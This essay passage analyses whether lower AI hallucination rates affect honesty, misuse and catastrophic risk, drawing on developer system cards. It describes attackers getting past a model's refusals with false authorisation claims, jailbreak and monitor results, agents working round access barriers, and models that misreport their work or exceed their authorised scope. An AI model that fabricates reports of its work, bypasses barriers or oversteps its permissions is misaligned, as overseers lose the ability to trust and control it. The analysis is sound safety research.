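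MASK would hardly detect that improvement. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, its answers were too inconsistent to count as a belief, so under MASK's rules none of them could be a lie. Defining dishonesty as contradicting a belief therefore excludes most bluffs. The broader definition used here includes them and is closer to how people judge each other. A doctor who confidently names a dose at random has been dishonest with the patient, even if she had no other dose in mind.

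But a hallucination rate can also fall because the model has learned more, and a model that has learned one chemist's birthday may present a guess as fact just as often when asked about another's. Abstention isn't always honest either, since a model that says "I don't know" when it does know lowers its hallucination rate by saying something false.

The inference is weakest for deliberate deception. A recall test gives a model no reason to deceive, so a good score can't show what the model would do if it had one. Knowing more facts doesn't remove a reason to deceive, either. Mythos 5.1 already knew that the moon landing was real, and teaching it more about the Apollo programme would not have changed what it wrote. It guessed more often than Mythos 5 on factual questions but made fewer false statements about files and finished work. Nobody could have predicted its results on the other two measures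 from its factual hallucination rate.

Developers could make the hallucination rate more informative about honesty by borrowing MASK's consistency check. For each wrong answer on a recall test, they could ask the same question several more times. If the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the error was probably an honest mistake. If it gave a different answer each time without expressing doubt, it was bluffing. A fall in honest mistakes would mean that the model had learned something or become more cautious, while a fall in bluffs, at equal accuracy, would be evidence of greater honesty. The check could miss some bluffs, because a model may settle on the same guess every time, but it would need only the questions and answer key that developers already have.

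## Whether fewer errors reduce misuse or catastrophic risk

A more accurate chatbot is less likely to hurt a patient by giving her a false answer about a dose. It is also less likely to waste a thief's time with an invented way into a company's network, so greater accuracy helps him too, unless something other than ignorance stops the model from giving him a method that works.

### Accurate answers for people who mean harm

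Making a model more accurate without changing anything else doesn't make it harder to misuse. It may make the model more useful to malicious users, since correct help works better than wrong help.

The argument that fewer errors make a model more useful for misuse doesn't cover every case. Scam e-mails work by deceiving people, so the model's factual accuracy matters little to a scammer. Errors can also cause harm, since someone who follows faulty instructions for handling a toxic substance may accidentally poison the neighbours. And a model can get much better at SimpleQA's questions about footballers without learning anything a terrorist could use. But knowledge rarely improves in only one field. In the models that Ren and colleagues studied, knowledge useful for biological weapons was strongly correlated with general capability.

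It also matters how a model comes to make fewer errors. It could reply to a harmful request in any of these ways:

| Reply | On a test of factual recall | Effect on the person asking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | Correct | Helps |
| Confident but wrong instructions | Error | Wastes time and may ruin the attempt |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | No help, but a hint to look elsewhere |
| "I won't help with that" | Abstention | No help, even if the model knows the answer |

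Replacing a model's wrong answers with correct ones helps an attacker, and replacing them with "I don't know" also helps because it keeps them from following a false lead. Only refusal hinders them, but a recall test counts both refusals and admissions of ignorance as abstentions.

A model that says "I don't know" because it lacks the knowledge will start to answer once it has learned more, whereas a refusal depends on what the request is for and can persist however much the model learns. A jailbreak can overcome a refusal but can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. Ignorance is therefore the stronger protection while it lasts, and a developer that removes it needs refusals, or safeguards outside the model, that hold up under attack.

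Errors matter most in long projects. Suppose an attacker's project has 20 steps, the model's mistakes are independent, and a single uncorrected mistake makes the project fail. If each step has a chance *e* of containing an uncorrected mistake, the chance of success is (1 − *e*)²⁰. The table compares a novice who corrects none of the model's mistakes with an expert who corrects 80% of them.

| Steps the model gets wrong | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds |
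|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 96% |

Halving the model's error rate from 10% to 5% triples the novice's chance of success but raises the expert's by less than a quarter. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they illustrate why accuracy most helps users who can't check the answers. The same improvement that benefits a litigant without a lawyer also makes an untrained would-be poisoner more dangerous.

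Anthropic asked specialists and non-specialists to try to plan attacks with a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans.

### Tests that count accuracy as danger

Developers' tests for biological risk look much like tests of factual accuracy, except that a high score is a warning. OpenAI ran four of them on GPT-5.5 Instant:

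| Test | What it scores | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology | 350 questions on solving laboratory problems | 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on correcting faulty published procedures | 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | About level |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

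All four evaluations give credit for correct answers to practical questions, which a hospital or university would also want from a laboratory assistant. If a new model made fewer mistakes on these questions, OpenAI could report the change as better factuality in one chapter and greater biological risk in another.

Refusals complicate these scores, just as abstentions complicate hallucination rates. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.5 Instant declined some questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers. To avoid underestimating what the model can do, OpenAI also reports a score that counts these replies as successes. The model scores slightly above the experts with this adjustment and below them without it. A careful evaluator of dangerous capabilities thus assumes that a model that refuses could have answered correctly, which would make no sense on a test of factual recall.

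Anthropic's specialists also rated the feasibility of the attack plans they had developed with Mythos 5.1. A plan with fundamental errors in several steps scores 0, and one that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes scores 3, so factual mistakes lower the feasibility score. The specialists judged the plans largely feasible, but Anthropic reports that none of them rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating of that help was 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time.

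Reliability counts as dangerous in cybersecurity too. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills, including consistency. An attacker whose methods work every time can do more damage and is less likely to be noticed. To test for consistency, OpenAI measures how often a model finds and exploits weaknesses in web applications on its first attempt. In another test, a model gets credit for a problem if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that became more reliable without learning anything new could improve on the first test without improving on the second.

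### Fabrication in an espionage campaign

Hallucinations have already hindered real attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people mainly approving important decisions.

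Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have login details, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

This is good evidence that fabrication hindered the attackers, but not that it protected many of the targets, since a few of the intrusions still succeeded. Anthropic does not estimate how long the checking took, and it cannot see what the group did with other companies' models.

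The false claims were also input hallucinations, because Claude was wrong about what it had found and achieved, whereas SimpleQA counts factual hallucinations. A model could learn every answer in SimpleQA and still report a password it had never tested. An attacker who directs a team of agents benefits from true reports as any other supervisor does, so the drop in input hallucinations and false completion claims in Mythos 5.1 would help him too.

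Claude should have refused this work. The attackers got round its training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies, and a model that knew more facts would not necessarily have doubted them. Being more accurate about the files it is given evidently doesn't make a model more sceptical of the person who supplied them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, despite its improvement on input hallucinations, was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

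### More accurate and easier to jailbreak

GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant but was worse at resisting jailbreaks, which suggests that greater accuracy does not by itself make a model harder to misuse. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results, including this decline, "directional rather than definitive" because it is still revising the test.

Other results from the same system card went both ways. The scores are the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's policies on deliberately difficult prompts:

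| Test | Comparison model | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0.806 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.925 (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0.934 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.927 (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0.957 |
| Biology, hard synthetic prompts | 0.813 (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 0.481 |
| The same, with automated monitors | 0.949 (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 0.923 |
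| Cybersecurity, prompts from real use | 0.928 (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 0.978 |

The declines on gore and sexual content are the only statistically significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant in this table, and they provide little evidence about whether the model would help someone do harm. OpenAI's gore policy covers gratuitously graphic descriptions. Help with violence falls under a separate category for violent wrongdoing, where the model scored slightly higher than before.

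The biology result is more relevant. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant stayed within policy less than half the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, which reasons for longer before it answers. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.3 Instant, so the newer Instant model can't be compared with its predecessor. When OpenAI added automated monitors that interrupt dangerous conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose to 92.3%. The monitors removed about 85% of the failures, and the way they work doesn't depend on the model's factual knowledge.

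None of this shows that better factuality caused the weaker results. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample: it made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI attributes the jailbreak resistance to robustness training, in which the model practises on jailbreaks generated by attacker models. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check whether Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it had seen. Astra still refused at a high rate. OpenAI needed separate training to make Astra resist misuse, and that training didn't prevent its accuracy from improving.

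But the two kinds of training can interfere with each other. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal in publicly available models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to distinguish the features linked to refusal from those linked to hallucination. They then protected the refusal features during further training, which preserved the model's safety without increasing hallucinations. A developer that trains a model to hallucinate less should therefore repeat its refusal tests afterwards.

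### Fabrication as a limit on dangerous abilities

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses false statements in two places. They count against the model in the alignment assessment, but in section 2.3.3, part of the chapter on catastrophic risk, they are evidence that the model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way.

Anthropic worries that AI systems able to replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers could destabilise international security, for example by accelerating work on weapons or on AI itself. Section 2.3.3 therefore lists ways Opus 4.8 fell short of a competent human researcher. Anthropic took five examples from about 5,600 sessions of internal use and labelled two of them "fabrication", which it defines as inventing key details that the model never observed.

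In one of the two, a user asked Claude to watch a set of proposed code changes and fix any failures until the changes were ready to merge. Claude repeatedly reported that it was monitoring them. At various times it had not started a monitoring process, the process had stopped, or it was reading the wrong data and missing failures. The user had to find several of these problems without Claude's help. After one correction, Claude wrote itself a rule about monitoring properly, then broke it several times.

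Anthropic concludes that such behaviour "would not be tolerated among Anthropic staff" and that Opus 4.8 is therefore not close to replacing its researchers. The examples don't show how often the model fabricates, because staff picked them by hand. Anthropic also accepts that they address only half of its threshold, because a model that sometimes makes things up could still speed up research dramatically.

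Anthropic uses the same reasoning in the card for Mythos 5.1, without quoting individual cases. It found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these faults concern behaviour or alignment, but counts them in the capability assessment because they limit how much work it can hand over to the model.

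False statements also affected Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. Two are a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The others are closer to hallucination:

- Mythos 5.1 almost never invents citations, but it occasionally misstates what the cited research found.
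- It gives estimates without any sign of doubt, and produces plans that ignore the limits it was told about, such as how much laboratory space is available.

Specialists also documented figures that were guesses and quantities that were wrong by about a factor of ten. Catching these mistakes takes expert knowledge, and a team that already had an expert would need the model less.

The same flaw can make a model both less trustworthy and less dangerous. Anthropic's alignment chapter assesses whether people can trust the model, and its chapter on catastrophic risk assesses what someone could accomplish with it. A fabricated result is a reason to trust the model less, but it also suggests that the model would be less useful to someone trying to cause a catastrophe.

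But that reassurance is unlikely to last. Developers are trying to remove these errors for good commercial reasons, and fewer errors would mean less protection. Users can weaken the protection too. Anthropic found that better prompts and software around the model partly remedied the disqualifying weaknesses, although gaps in knowledge and originality remained. The tests may also have exaggerated the faults, because Anthropic's specialists used a version without safeguards, in which the company suspects the faults are somewhat worse. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold.

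### The case that reliable models make catastrophes less likely

So far, accuracy has mostly seemed to help dangerous people. But some catastrophes would begin with an unintended mistake, and accuracy helps protect against those.

An agent that controls part of a power grid could kill a repair crew without any hostile aim, by wrongly concluding that a line was switched off. Anthropic's definition of its main misalignment threat allows for something like this, since it covers systems directed towards dangerous actions "either deliberately or inadvertently". As companies give agents more control over important systems, the damage from a single false belief could grow even if such beliefs became rarer.

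OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces offer some evidence on accidents of this kind. The agents use software for e-mail, sales and project management, and the tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. OpenAI reports that, without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Sol did something destructive in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none.

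Confusing two similar files is a factual error, so better accuracy may explain part of Astra's improvement. But when OpenAI gave Sol the approval policy, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% without any change in the model's knowledge. Requiring the agent to get approval before acting could therefore have prevented more than half of these outcomes.

Other failures involve no false belief. In one test, agents meet a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both models could see the barrier, so the difference was in how they responded to it, and no recall test would have detected that. OpenAI thinks misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from reading the user's instructions too permissively. Overestimating what a user has allowed is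 arguably a factual mistake, but hallucination tests rarely cover permission.

Errors could also be disastrous in government decisions. Suppose two countries are close to war, and an adviser asks a model what a treaty obliges the other side to do. The model invents a clause, the adviser has no time to read the treaty, and the minister orders a response to a violation that never happened. The Mississippi court order shows that invented material can get into an official decision, although the parties in that case had time to challenge it. In a crisis, accuracy may be good for everyone, since even rival governments usually want to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding. The argument about malicious users doesn't apply there.

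Perhaps the strongest argument concerns AI safety research. If developers hand more of this work to AI systems, they will need to know that the results are real. Anthropic's other example of fabrication by Opus 4.8 comes from this field. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, asked Claude to find out which model had produced a set of transcripts. Claude sent a second agent to investigate, which couldn't settle the question and guessed Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that Claude then presented this guess as a fact it had verified. A colleague who had created the data told the researcher that it came from Haiku 4.5.

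The researcher could ask the colleague, so little harm was done. Otherwise, the researcher might have attributed findings about one model to another model. A developer that relied on many misattributed findings could wrongly conclude that a dangerous system was safe and deploy it.

Reliable automated researchers would also speed up work that makes models more powerful, which is why Anthropic treats automated research as a threat. Whether reliability reduces risk overall depends partly on which kind of research gains more, and there is some reason to think safety research does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. In findings quoted by Anthropic, METR said the model was particularly strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback, but below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments.

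Safety research probably has more to gain from truthful AI reports than capabilities research does. Researchers soon find out if a method for speeding up training doesn't work, but a false claim that a model has no hidden aims could go unnoticed until it was too late. This benefit depends on the model being truthful about its own work and about doubtful conclusions, and a lower error rate on history questions would be weak evidence of that.

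Defenders also benefit from accuracy. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for defence, and says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. It also ran a biology exercise in which small teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Anthropic reports that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists still noticed drawbacks that the model missed, so a more accurate model would probably have helped the defenders more.

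It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from fewer errors. Attackers can often test a stolen password in seconds, so they may tolerate invented results better than defenders, who have to investigate every false alarm. In that case, fewer errors would help defenders more. Biological attacks could be different, because a novice can't easily find out that an instruction is wrong, and preventing the harm may take much longer than causing it.

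Greater reliability also adds to the risk if the model is misaligned. The misalignment threat Anthropic describes requires a system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. Companies are more likely to rely on a model that is almost always right and to give it that access. A misaligned model's record of accuracy would therefore help put it in a position to pursue its own aims.

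### What the safety frameworks track

If developers thought that factual errors were a direct source of catastrophic risk, they would presumably track them in their safety frameworks. None of the three leading developers gives hallucination a category of its own:

| Developer | Main risks with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
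| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |

The Google DeepMind row describes the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. In most of these categories, a more capable model is closer to the threshold, so answering relevant questions more accurately can only move a model toward it. The EU's code of practice comes closest to tracking hallucination, which it treats as a tendency that may contribute to other risks.

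In the decisions they have explained publicly, developers have also based safeguards on a model's capabilities. OpenAI applied its safeguards for highly capable models to GPT-5.5 Instant because of its biological and cyber abilities. It based the cyber decision on tests at a much higher reasoning effort than ChatGPT uses for that model. After concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter safeguards.

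OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't always disclose accurately what it had done and didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The inaccurate disclosures were a problem of honesty about its own work, and no public account of the decision attributes it to wrong answers on factual questions.

A model's factual hallucination rate can matter little to its catastrophic risk rating. Mythos 5.1 gave more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, but when Anthropic reassessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, it judged that nothing in the alignment chapter implied a higher risk than Mythos 5 had posed. Anthropic had already raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

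In its decision on biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic counted unreliable statements as evidence that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold. If the model had represented the scientific literature accurately and qualified its estimates properly, Anthropic would have had two fewer reasons for that conclusion.
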